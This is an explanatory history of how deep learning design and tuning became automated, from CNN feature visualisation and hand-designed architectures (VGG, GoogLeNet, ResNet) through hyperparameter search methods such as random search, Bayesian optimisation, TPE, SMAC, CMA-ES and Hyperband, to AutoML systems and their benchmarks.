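The lowest filters were easy to inspect because each is a tiny picture. Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* notes that some resembled filters people had designed. Filters in later layers take hundreds of feature maps as input, so their weights are hard to interpret by themselves. According to *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), people improved these networks mainly by trial and error until 2013.

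Zeiler and Fergus traced a feature back to the pixels that had triggered it. They ran an image through the network, kept one output in a chosen layer and set the rest of that layer to zero. They then worked backwards through the network to the pixels, putting pooled values back where the maxima had been, removing negative values and applying the transposed filters. For each feature, they did this with the nine validation images that activated it most strongly. Features in the second layer responded to corners and patches of colour, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces, and those in the fifth to whole objects in various poses. The reconstructions also showed that one fifth-layer feature, which responded to images that seemed to have nothing in common, was responding to the grass in the background.

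Looking at what a network had learned also helped with its design. Zeiler and Fergus saw that AlexNet's first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. In the second layer they saw artefacts caused by moving the first layer's filters four pixels at a time. They shrank the first layer's filters to 7 by 7 pixels and moved them two pixels at a time, and the top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

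They slid a grey square over an image and recorded the classifier's answers to test what it relied on. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the answer changed to "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to lettering, but covering the wheel hurt the classification most. Knowing what a feature responds to most strongly is therefore not enough to explain the classifier's answer. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the reconstruction method gave no recognisable images for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, and *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that interpreting such pictures is subjective. People who used learned features, unlike users of HOG, had to find out afterwards what each feature meant.

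### Designing deeper networks by hand

With features now learned, researchers competed on architecture. Simonyan and Zisserman, at Oxford, isolated one choice. In a family of networks known as VGG, they held the rest of the design nearly constant and varied the depth from 11 to 19 layers. They could afford this because they used 3 by 3 filters almost everywhere. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7 by 7 area as one layer of large filters, with fewer weights. If each layer receives and produces C feature maps, the counts are

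$$3 \times (3^2 C^2) = 27C^2 \quad\text{against}\quad 7^2 C^2 = 49C^2$$

Error fell as the networks got deeper and levelled off at 19 layers. Each network took two to three weeks to train on four GPUs, so trying many alternatives was impractical. At first, the deeper networks did not train reliably from random weights, so the pair trained the 11-layer network and copied some of its layers into the others.

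VGG came second in the 2014 contest with an error of 7.32%, behind GoogLeNet at 6.67%. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, which is built from units called Inception modules. Each module applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters and pooling to the same input, then stacks the results. The larger filters take a lot of computation, so 1 by 1 filters first condense their input to fewer maps. In the first module, 32 filters of size 5 by 5 applied to 192 maps would need 153,600 weights. Condensing the 192 maps to 16 first cuts this to 15,872, about a tenth, with 3,072 weights for the condensing and 12,800 for the 5 by 5 filters. GoogLeNet had a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Part of its winning margin came from averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each photograph. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07%.

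Szegedy and colleagues wrote that balancing the computation in such a network "requires careful manual design at this point". They chose the three filter sizes more for convenience than necessity, and they doubted whether the theory that had guided them explained the network's success. They thought the most convincing proof that it did would be an automated system that used the same principles to design good networks for other fields.

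Adding still more layers caused a different problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers and got top-1 errors of 27.94% and 28.54%. The deeper network was also worse on its training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. A 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input along unchanged, yet training failed to find such a solution.

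Their remedy was to make passing the input along easy. A block of layers that would otherwise compute some function of its input x now computes only a correction F(x), and a shortcut adds the input back:

$$y = F(x) + x, \qquad F(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x)$$

If a block works best by passing its input through unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero. The shortcut adds no parameters. For a single number x, the slope of y = F(x) + x is F′(x) + 1, so part of the error signal reaches earlier layers without passing through the weights. But He and colleagues had checked that signals did not vanish in their ordinary networks, so they doubted that vanishing signals had held those networks back, and they left the cause open.

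Shortcuts barely changed the 18-layer network's error, which was 27.88%, but reduced the 34-layer network's to 25.03%. A combination of six such networks, called ResNets, with up to 152 layers, won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, lower than a trained person's. Designers still had to choose the number of layers carefully, because adding more could make results worse. On a smaller dataset, a 1,202-layer ResNet fitted its training images almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer one.

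### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, draws a general conclusion from this history and others like it. He argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he reasons, the methods that win in the long run are those that can use ever more of it, namely search and learning. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that assumed little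 beyond convolution replaced SIFT. Sutton concludes that researchers should build programs that can make discoveries, rather than programs that contain what people have already discovered.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the human work had moved elsewhere. People designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. They also designed each architecture and training schedule, and they put what they wanted a network to learn into the labels. Brooks cites a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they recognise red in different kinds of light. Brooks argues that gathering enough images to teach a network this would build in knowledge just as much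 as programming it directly would.

Sutton and Brooks disagree partly because Sutton looks at which methods perform best in the end, while Brooks counts all the resources they require, including human ingenuity. AlexNet's designers had described convolution much as Brooks does. They wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the problem, so the model needed a lot of prior knowledge, which convolution supplied. But features trained once on ImageNet also worked for recognizing birds, flowers and indoor scenes, so each new task took less human design than before, which is consistent with Sutton's argument.

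ResNet is a harder case for both. Doubling the computation in an ordinary network by adding layers made it worse, and researchers had to devise a shortcut between layers to make the extra ones useful. But the shortcut contains no knowledge of images, and much the same one appears in the transformer, a language network designed by hand in 2017 that was hard to beat with later automated searches. Sutton could fairly call the shortcut a general method for using more computation.

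Brooks also warned that computer chips were improving more slowly and that rising costs would shut out universities. The largest training runs did become too expensive for universities, but the computing power available for AI kept growing fast because companies bought many more chips, and better ones. This growth made it affordable to train thousands of candidate networks and let a program choose among them, which would automate part of the design work that Brooks had pointed to.

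## Tuning becomes a search problem, 2011 to 2018

Networks that learned their own features still needed someone to choose their settings. In 2011, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues wrote in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that there were usually between ten and perhaps fifty of these settings. They noted that several recent records in image classification had come from tuning known methods better rather than from new ideas about learning, and argued that researchers should treat tuning as a formal part of the learning algorithm.

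### Tuning by hand and by grid

One of the two methods that most researchers combined at the time was grid search, in which a person lists a few values for each setting and a program trains a model for every combination. Grid search takes little code, and many computers can share the work because no trial depends on another, but it is slow. One team had tuned three settings of a text model on a 6 × 6 × 8 grid, which has 288 combinations. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams repeated that search in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012). Each training run took five to ten hours, so the whole grid needed 60 to 120 days of processor time.

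The other method was tuning by hand. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) quotes a description of how Hugo Larochelle and colleagues did this in 2007. They were tuning deep belief networks, which use Hinton's layer-by-layer training. Larochelle's team started with a fairly small network and a few learning rates between 0.1 and 0.0001. They checked which way the validation error moved, picked further values accordingly, and then tried making all the layers larger. The three-layer networks took 41 trials per dataset on average, though one dataset took 13 and another 102.

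Hand tuning makes good use of each trial because the person learns from earlier results and earlier datasets. Its main drawback is that nobody else can repeat it exactly. Grid search is repeatable, but the deep belief networks in Bergstra and Bengio's version of the experiment had up to 32 settings, and a grid with two values for each of the 32 would have more than four billion combinations.

### Random search

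Bergstra and Bengio proposed replacing the grid with random draws from the same ranges. A program draws a value for every setting, trains the model, and repeats. Suppose a network has two settings and only one of them affects the score much. A three by three grid tests only three values of the important setting, three times each. Nine random trials test nine different values, and nobody has to know beforehand which setting is important. The difference grows with the number of settings. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that with 60 trials and six settings, a grid can test only about two values of each setting, while random search tests 60.

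This argument assumes that only a few settings matter, so Bergstra and Bengio tested that assumption. They tuned seven settings of a network with one hidden layer on eight image datasets, and random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. They then estimated how strongly the score depended on each setting and found that between one and four settings mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied. The penalty on large weights was important for some datasets, and the number of hidden units was important for another. A grid designed carefully for one dataset would therefore have tried many values of the wrong settings on the next.

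A popular rule says that 60 random trials are enough. The reasoning is short. Call a trial a hit if its settings are among the best 5% of the search space. Each random trial misses with probability 0.95, and the trials are independent, so the chance of at least one hit in T trials is

$$P(\text{hit}) = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^T, \qquad 1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$$

As a rule, 60 random trials have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations, however many settings there are. That makes the rule sound better than it is, because a combination can rank in the best 5% and still score poorly. If only one combination in a thousand trains well, most of the best 5% are poor. For the best 1%, the chance in 60 trials is only 45%, and reaching 95% takes 299 trials. The rule also can't help if the good values lie outside the ranges searched. Because validation scores are noisy,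 the trial with the best score may not be the one that landed in the best 5%.

Good regions also tend to shrink as more settings matter, and Franceschi and colleagues give a formula for how quickly this can happen. If m settings matter and each must fall in the correct half of its range, a random trial has a 1 in 2^m chance of success. A 95% chance of at least one success then takes 95 trials for five settings and 3,067 for ten.

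The deep belief networks were a harder test. Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials on each of eight datasets. Compared with the networks Larochelle's team had found by hand, theirs were better on one dataset, equally good on four and worse on three. This is a respectable result for a method that makes no use of experience, but the manual searches that beat it had used far fewer trials.

### Bayesian optimisation

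Bayesian optimisation, a method from the 1970s, uses the results of all past trials to choose the next one, whereas random search ignores them. It starts with a few trials, often random ones, and fits a surrogate model to the results to predict the validation loss of untried settings. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar losses. For any list of settings λ, it gives a prediction μ(λ) and a standard deviation σ(λ), which is small near past trials and large far from them.

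The program then needs a rule for choosing the next trial. Picking the lowest predicted loss would keep it close to the best settings so far. A common alternative is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new trial would beat the best loss so far, counting a worse result as zero. For a Gaussian process there is an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda) = \sigma(\lambda)\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \varphi(\gamma)\big], \qquad \gamma = \frac{L_{\text{best}} - \mu(\lambda)}{\sigma(\lambda)}$$

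Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at γ, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of γ. Expected improvement is high where the surrogate predicts a good result, where its prediction is uncertain, or both. Computing it doesn't require training the candidates, so the program can compare thousands of them and train only the one with the highest expected improvement. It then adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats the process.

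Take a network with one setting to tune, the learning rate. A rate of 0.001 has given an error of 6%, and a rate of 0.1 has given 9%. Assume that before any trials the surrogate predicts 8% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that errors at rates a factor of ten apart have a correlation of 0.61, falling to 0.14 for a factor of a hundred. There are three candidates for the next trial. For a rate of 0.0001, the surrogate predicts 6.70% with a standard deviation of 1.58, so

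$$\gamma = \frac{6 - 6.70}{1.58} = -0.44, \qquad \mathrm{EI} = 1.58 \times (-0.44 \times 0.33 + 0.36) \approx 0.34$$

The table gives the same calculation for the other candidates, and again for the next round, supposing that the rate of 0.0001 gives an error of 9%.

| Learning rate | Prediction after two trials (%) | Expected improvement | Prediction after three trials (%) | Expected improvement |
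|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.70 ± 1.58 | 0.34 | (tried: 9) | – |
| 0.0005 | 6.01 ± 0.58 | 0.22 | 6.75 ± 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 7.47 ± 1.19 | 0.06 | 6.75 ± 1.08 | 0.16 |

In the first round, 0.0005 has the lowest predicted error, but the program tries 0.0001 because its result is much less certain. The error there turns out to be high, which changes the predictions for both 0.0005 and 0.01. The error now falls steeply between 0.0001 and 0.001, and a smooth curve would probably keep falling a little further, so the predicted error for 0.01 drops. Both candidates now have the same predicted error, and the program picks 0.01 because a large improvement is still plausible only at that value.

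The surrogate has settings of its own, such as how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Snoek and colleagues found that averaging over many plausible values of these settings worked better than relying on one estimate. They also used a second surrogate to predict how long each trial would take, so that the program could maximise expected improvement per second. On the text model with the 288-point grid, their method found better settings than the grid search had, with a fraction of the training runs.

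Snoek and colleagues' best-known result was on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Before AlexNet, Krizhevsky had tuned a three-layer convolutional network by hand to a test error of 18%, which equalled the best published result. Snoek and colleagues used their program to find values for nine of the network's settings, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the penalties on large weights, and cut the error to 14.98%. The new learning rate was about a hundredth of Krizhevsky's, and the new weight penalty for the second layer was about a tenth of that for the first.

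The size of this improvement is doubtful. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, could not reproduce it after getting the settings from Snoek's team. With their own best settings, the same architecture reached 17.0% error when trained on the training and validation images together. Another team's automated search had reached 17.2%. A lead of about one percentage point over the expert is therefore better supported than a lead of three.

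### TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES

Gaussian processes suit a modest number of numerical settings and a few hundred trials at most. The computation grows with the cube of the number of trials, and the basic version works poorly with yes-or-no choices and with settings that exist only in some networks. Three other methods avoid these problems.

Bergstra and colleagues introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, which models the settings of good trials instead of predicting a score from the settings. In their experiments, it counted the best 15% of past trials as good and fitted one probability distribution, ℓ, to the settings of those trials and another, g, to the rest. It then drew 100 candidates from ℓ and trained the one with the highest ratio ℓ/g, whose settings were common among good trials and rare among the others. Bergstra and colleagues proved that this choice also maximises expected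 improvement, measured against the 15% threshold instead of the best score. The method is called "tree-structured" because the program first draws the number of layers and then draws settings only for layers that exist.

They compared the methods on the two datasets where random search had struggled most with deep belief networks. On the first, which involved telling convex shapes from others, 200 trials of TPE led to a test error of 14.1%, against 16.7% for a Gaussian process, 18.6% for hand tuning and 19.0% for random search. On the second, which showed rotated digits over photographs, the errors were 44.6%, 47.1%, 47.4% and 50.5%, in the same order. The comparison favoured TPE somewhat, because hand tuning had used only 82 trials on the first dataset and 27 on the second, and because the researchers let TPE search beyond the original ranges but kept the Gaussian process and random search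 inside them.

*Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration*, by Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, also appeared in 2011. It presented SMAC, which keeps the surrogate but uses a random forest for it, a collection of decision trees each fitted to a different random sample of the past trials. The trees' average gives the prediction, and their disagreement gives the uncertainty. A tree splits the trials by conditions such as whether the network has a third layer, so it easily handles choices between alternatives and settings that depend on other settings. SMAC was designed to tune any kind of algorithm, including ones whose performance varies a lot from run to run. It compares each new candidate with the current best, one run at a time, and its designers reported in slides on the method that it very often rejects a poor candidate after a single run.

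CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, has no surrogate. It keeps a cloud of probability over the settings, described by a centre m, a step size s and a matrix A that stretches and tilts the cloud. In each round it draws a group of candidates

$$\lambda_i = m + s\,A z_i$$

where each z is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve. It ranks the candidates by score, moves the centre towards the better ones (the better half, in the version that *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) sets out), and then adjusts the step size and the shape of the cloud. If good candidates tend to combine a high learning rate with a large batch, for instance, the cloud stretches in that direction. The calculation is very quick, and all the candidates in a round can train at the same time.

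The best search method depends mostly on the number of trials. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, tuned 19 settings of a digit classifier on 30 GPUs. A thousand half-hour trials took 17 hours; on one machine they would have taken nearly 21 days. TPE was ahead for about the first 200 trials and CMA-ES after that. The Gaussian process methods did poorly, and once they had 100 results, they needed about half an hour to propose the next 30 candidates. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *An Evaluation of Sequential Model-Based Optimization for Expensive Blackbox Functions*, found a similar pattern on standard test functions. SMAC usually beat CMA-ES with ten trials per setting, but CMA-ES gained more from a hundred. Few people had the computing power for a hundred full training runs per setting, so another way to improve the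 search was to reduce the computation each trial needed.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Someone who watches a network train can often see within minutes that it is going badly, and stop it. Successive halving automates this. It trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst, trains the survivors for longer, and repeats. The original version drops half each time, but dropping two thirds is common. In an example from Li and colleagues, which uses LeNet on the MNIST digits, the program draws 81 random candidates and trains each for one pass through the data. It keeps the best 27 and trains them for 3 passes, then the best 9 for 9 passes, the best 3 for 27, and the last one for 81. Each of the five rounds takes 81 passes, so the total is 405 even if every round restarts training from scratch. Training all 81 candidates in full would take 6,561.

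The procedure fails when early scores are misleading. Suppose one candidate has a high learning rate, reaches 5% error after one pass, and never gets below 3%. Another has a low learning rate and still has 20% error after one pass, but would reach 2% after 81 passes. If 27 candidates are below 20% after the first pass, the program drops the second candidate. Li and colleagues describe a comparison as safe when each candidate's error is within half the gap between the two final errors of its own final value. For final errors of 2% and 3%, that means within half a percentage point, which may not happen until late in training.

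A similar problem arises when the short trials use less data rather than fewer passes. The best maximum depth for decision trees usually increases with the amount of data, so a search on small samples would favour trees too shallow for the full dataset. Li and colleagues recommend instead tuning a setting that depends less on the size of the dataset, such as the minimum number of examples at the end of each branch.

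Nobody knows in advance how early it is safe to start dropping candidates, so Hyperband tries several schedules. In the LeNet example it runs five. The first is the one above, and the next three start with 27, 9 and 6 candidates and train them for 3, 9 and 27 passes before dropping any. The last is ordinary random search, which trains 5 candidates for the full 81 passes, so it never drops a slow starter. The schedule that began with 27 candidates worked best for LeNet, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to know which schedule was best.

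In tests on CIFAR-10 and on rotated digits over photographs, Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times as fast as random search and more than ten times as fast as standard Bayesian methods. Most of the gain came from stopping poor runs early. In nearly all of these experiments, the most aggressive early-stopping schedule, used alone, did better than Hyperband. On a third dataset, of house numbers, SMAC with an early-stopping rule also beat Hyperband.

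Results on 117 further datasets were much less impressive. Many of the models trained in seconds, so there was little time to save. A random search with twice the budget ranked better on average than Hyperband or the Bayesian methods, and nearly all the test errors differed from those of plain random search by less than half a percentage point. The Bayesian methods had a larger lead on the validation data than on the test data, which suggests that they had overfitted the validation set.

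Hyperband draws its candidates at random instead of using earlier results to choose them. According to *DEHB* (2021), this can make it worse than Bayesian optimisation in long searches. The two methods are easy to combine, because Bayesian optimisation chooses candidates and Hyperband decides how long to train them. By 2018 researchers had combined them in methods such as BOHB, which draws Hyperband's candidates from a model similar to TPE's.

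### Ranges, metrics and budgets

All these programs searched a space that a person had defined. Loshchilov and Hutter, for example, listed 19 settings and gave each a range, such as 8 to 256 filters in the first layer and dropout rates from 0 to 0.8. They also had to choose scales. Their starting learning rate for one training method ran from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase took up an equal share of the range. On an ordinary scale, about 90% of random draws would have been above 0.01, so the search would rarely have tested smaller rates.

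Researchers also chose the metric, which was the lowest validation error each candidate reached within 5 or 30 minutes of training. By this measure, a large network that needs two hours to train scores worse than a small one that learns quickly, so the time limit partly determines which architecture is selected. Running trials on small models to save compute raises the same problem, because the best settings can change with model size, although researchers later found ways to transfer some settings from small models to large ones.

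The searches left better records than hand tuning did. Anyone could read the list of trials with their settings and scores, rerun the search, or use the results to estimate which settings mattered, as Bergstra and Bengio did. But the records didn't show why a combination worked. Snoek and colleagues could report that their program had chosen a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the expert's, but they couldn't tell why from the search alone.

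*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES, which were still strong enough to serve as the standard. To limit human influence on the comparison, the researchers used a program to extract the list of 14 settings from the training code, but they still set the ranges by hand.

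## Software that assembles whole pipelines, 2013 to 2021

A tuning program needs a model to tune, and in most of the searches described so far a person had already picked one. John Rice, a computer scientist at Purdue University, gave the problem of picking a general form in 1976 and called it algorithm selection. A user has a problem x and a set 𝒜 of algorithms that could solve it. The user measures some features f(x) of the problem and wants a rule S that turns them into the choice with the best performance p:

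$$S(f(x)) \in \arg\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} p(A, x)$$

When the problem is sorting a list, the features might be the list's length and how nearly sorted it already is. In machine learning, the problem is a whole dataset, and it is much less obvious which features predict that one learning algorithm will beat another. The alternative is to try the algorithms on the dataset, which takes more computation but doesn't require a theory of which features matter.

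### One search for the algorithm and its settings

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, took this second route with WEKA, a free collection of machine learning programs. Their tool, which they presented at a conference in 2013, treats the algorithm as one more setting. Let each algorithm A⁽ʲ⁾ have its own set of possible settings Λ⁽ʲ⁾, and split the training data into K parts for cross-validation. The task is then to find

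$$A^{*}, \lambda^{*} \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} L\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

where L is the error on the i-th part after training on the others. Making the two choices in turn can give a worse answer. Suppose a random forest has 7% error with default settings and 6% after tuning, while a support vector machine has 12% and 5%. Someone who picks the better default and then tunes it ends up with 6%, whereas the joint search can reach 5%.

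Most settings in such a space apply only when other settings have certain values. At the top of Auto-WEKA's space, one yes-or-no setting determines whether to use a single algorithm or a combination, and another determines whether to select features first. If the program uses a single algorithm, a further setting selects one of 27 basic algorithms, and that algorithm's own settings become active. Otherwise, the program uses one of ten methods that wrap a basic algorithm, or one of two that combine up to five of them. The space has 786 settings in total. If each had at most ten values, there would be more than 10⁴⁷ combinations, most of them from combining five algorithms. Auto-WEKA searched this space with SMAC or TPE, the two Bayesian optimisation methods that could handle conditional settings.

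Thornton and colleagues tested Auto-WEKA on 21 datasets. Choosing an algorithm by reputation was risky, since each of WEKA's 39 algorithms was at least 22% worse than the best one on at least one dataset. As a demanding baseline, they ran a random search over grids of settings for all 27 basic algorithms, which took an average of 400 processor hours per dataset. Auto-WEKA used 120 hours and had a lower cross-validation error on 20 of the 21 datasets. Its advantage was smaller on test data, where it beat both the random search and the best default algorithm on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. It did best on all 11 of the largest datasets.

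Auto-WEKA was more prone to overfitting on smaller datasets. On a dataset of German bank customers with 700 training examples, its SMAC version had a cross-validation error of 19.59%, compared with 22.45% for the best default algorithm. But on the 300 test customers, it made 85 mistakes and the default made 82. Thornton and colleagues held out 30% of the training data to warn users of such cases, but they described the warning as a weak signal.

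Auto-WEKA was also limited to the algorithms in WEKA, which included no convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, Auto-WEKA's best test error was 62.39%, while the convolutional network that Krizhevsky had tuned by hand had an error of 18%.

### Starting from similar datasets

Auto-WEKA started every search from scratch, without using results from earlier ones. *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, by Feurer, Springenberg and colleagues, introduced Auto-sklearn in 2015, which brought back Rice's features to give the search a better start. Auto-sklearn builds pipelines from scikit-learn, a popular Python library. Its search covers 15 classification algorithms, 14 ways of transforming the features, and four kinds of data preparation, such as filling in missing values, with 110 settings in all.

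Before releasing auto-sklearn, its designers ran SMAC for 24 hours on each of 140 public datasets and stored the best pipeline for each. They also described every dataset by 38 numbers, such as how many examples and classes it has and how skewed its values are. Given a new dataset, auto-sklearn computes the same 38 numbers, finds the 25 datasets with the closest numbers, and tries their stored pipelines first. Bayesian optimisation then continues the search from these results. TabPFN, a later pretrained network, took learning across datasets much further.

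The second addition uses the models that a search would otherwise discard. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, and it works best when the models are individually accurate but make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. Real errors overlap, so the gain is smaller. Auto-sklearn starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the combined score on held-out data. It does this 50 times and may pick the same model more than once, so a model picked ten times has a fifth of the vote. Feurer and colleagues found that giving all models equal votes worked badly and that more elaborate weighting methods overfitted the held-out data.

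Even without these two additions, auto-sklearn did significantly better than Auto-WEKA on six of Auto-WEKA's 21 datasets and tied on 12. With them, it won the first phase of an international AutoML contest, in which programs had to handle new datasets with no human help. AutoML, short for automated machine learning, had by then become the name for such software.

### Evolved pipelines and stacked ensembles

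Auto-sklearn fills in a fixed template, with at most one feature transformation before the classifier. TPOT, the Tree-based Pipeline Optimization Tool, also changes the shape of the pipeline. *A Survey of Open Source Automation Tools for Data Science Predictions* (2022) notes that TPOT can send copies of the data through different steps before a final classifier combines them. For example, one branch might compress the features while another keeps the ten most informative.

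TPOT finds the shape of a pipeline by genetic programming, as *Evaluation of a Tree-based Pipeline Optimization Tool for Automating Data Science* (2016) explains. It starts with a population of pipelines, scores each, and makes new ones from the better ones by inserting, removing or altering steps and settings. Olson, Urbanowicz and colleagues described the first tests, on simulated and real genetic data, in *Automating biomedical data science through tree-based pipeline optimization* (2016). They reported that TPOT had found useful new ways to construct features, but that its pipelines tended to overfit.

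A later version therefore searches for pipelines that are both accurate and short. It ranks one pipeline above another only if the first is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A pipeline with three steps and 90% accuracy eliminates one with five steps and 89%, but not one with nine steps and 90.2%. Favoring short pipelines restrains the search but does not remove the bias described earlier, because the version evaluated in 2016 still returned the most accurate pipeline it had found.

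AutoGluon, which Amazon released in 2020, mostly combines many models instead of searching for the best one. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) argue in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that this is a better use of the time. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022) describe its three layers in *AMLB*. The first is a preset list of models of different types, trained directly on the data. The second has models of the same types, but each also receives the first layer's predictions as extra features, a technique called stacking. A second-layer model might learn, for instance, that one first-layer model is reliable for young customers and another for old ones. The third layer combines the second layer's predictions by the same step-by-step selection that auto-sklearn uses.

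A model's predictions are more accurate for its own training examples than for new ones. If stacking used those predictions, the second layer would learn to rely on whichever model had memorised the most. AutoGluon avoids this by training several copies of each model on different parts of the data and giving the next layer only each copy's predictions for examples it was not trained on.

Erickson and colleagues tested AutoGluon on 50 tasks and found that it often beat the best result that any competitor achieved on the same task. AutoGluon does no tuning, so its designers had in effect made the outer loop's decisions in advance by choosing models and settings that usually work.

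### Features from linked tables

All these tools expect one table with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Company data usually sits in several linked tables, which someone has to condense into one first. In 2015 James Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni at MIT published Deep Feature Synthesis, an algorithm that does much of this work by following the links between tables.

Suppose a shop wants to predict which customers will buy again. One table lists its customers, Ana and Ben, and another lists their orders.

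| Order | Customer | Amount | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 20 | Saturday |
| 2 | Ana | 40 | Tuesday |
| 3 | Ben | 15 | Friday |
| 4 | Ben | 25 | Saturday |
| 5 | Ben | 80 | Sunday |

The algorithm applies summary functions such as count, mean and maximum to each customer's orders, which gives 2, 30 and 40 for Ana and 3, 40 and 80 for Ben. It can also compute new columns within a table, such as whether an order fell on a weekend, and then summarise them. The mean of the weekend column is the share of orders placed at weekends, which is one half for Ana and two thirds for Ben. "Deep" refers to this stacking of functions, not to deep networks. With a third table of the items in each order, the algorithm could total the items in each order and then average the totals for each customer.

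This partly achieves what Samuel wanted, a program that generates its own terms, although people still supply the tables, the links and the list of functions. The features are also readable, because each is a short formula over named columns. Their number grows quickly with depth, so Kanter and Veeramachaneni's full system, the Data Science Machine, reduced them to a smaller set before fitting and tuning a model.

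They entered the system in three data science contests, where it beat 615 of 906 human teams. In its best contest, it beat 85.6% of the teams and reached 95.7% of the top score. In another, it beat fewer than half the teams but still reached 94% of the top score. These percentages of the top score somewhat overstate how close it came to the top, because the contests used a metric called AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. If the winner scored 0.70, a system with 94% of that would score 0.658, and its lead over guessing would be only 79% of the winner's.

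### How much the systems differ

Designers usually tested their tools on datasets they had chosen themselves, which made published results hard to compare. In *An Open Source AutoML Benchmark*, Gijsbers, LeDell and colleagues (2019) set up common tests with help from the tools' developers. They ran four systems on 39 datasets and scaled the results so that 0 is the score of a constant guess based on how common each class is, and 1 is the score of a random forest with one tuned setting, which was meant as a strong but simple baseline. The table gives the results for four of the datasets after four hours of search. H2O AutoML, one of the four systems, combines the results of a random search by stacking.

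| Task | Auto-WEKA | auto-sklearn | TPOT | H2O AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person has a high income | 1.000 | 1.045 | 1.048 | 1.049 |
| Whether a bank's customer accepts an offer | 0.950 | 1.012 | 1.008 | 1.015 |
| Who wins from a Connect Four position | −1.565 | 1.184 | 1.276 | 1.409 |
| Type of tree cover on a plot of land | −0.361 | 0.976 | 0.933 | 0.856 |

Auto-WEKA did worst, and it seemed to overfit more on longer runs. The other three systems usually scored close to each other and to the random forest. H2O AutoML's median score over the datasets it finished was about 1.05, meaning that on a typical task its improvement over a constant guess was about 5% larger than the forest's. No system beat even an untuned forest on every dataset.

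The larger benchmark of 2022 covered nine systems and 104 tasks. AutoGluon ranked first in almost every setting and TPOT last, with the others close together. Only TPOT ranked below the tuned random forest, though only AutoGluon and LightAutoML were significantly better than the forest in every setting. Four hours of search gave only slightly better results than one. Gijsbers and colleagues suspected that the search spaces were limiting the other systems, since a program that can't build stacked ensembles won't match one that can, however long it runs. But the tools differ in so many ways that the benchmark can't separate the effect of stacking from that of the underlying algorithms.

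AutoGluon's accuracy also made it very slow at prediction. Prediction speeds differed between systems by several orders of magnitude, and the most accurate models were among the slowest. Some runs produced no model, mostly because a large dataset made them exceed the memory or time limit. The benchmark scored those runs as if they had predicted a constant, so its rankings reflect reliability as well as accuracy.

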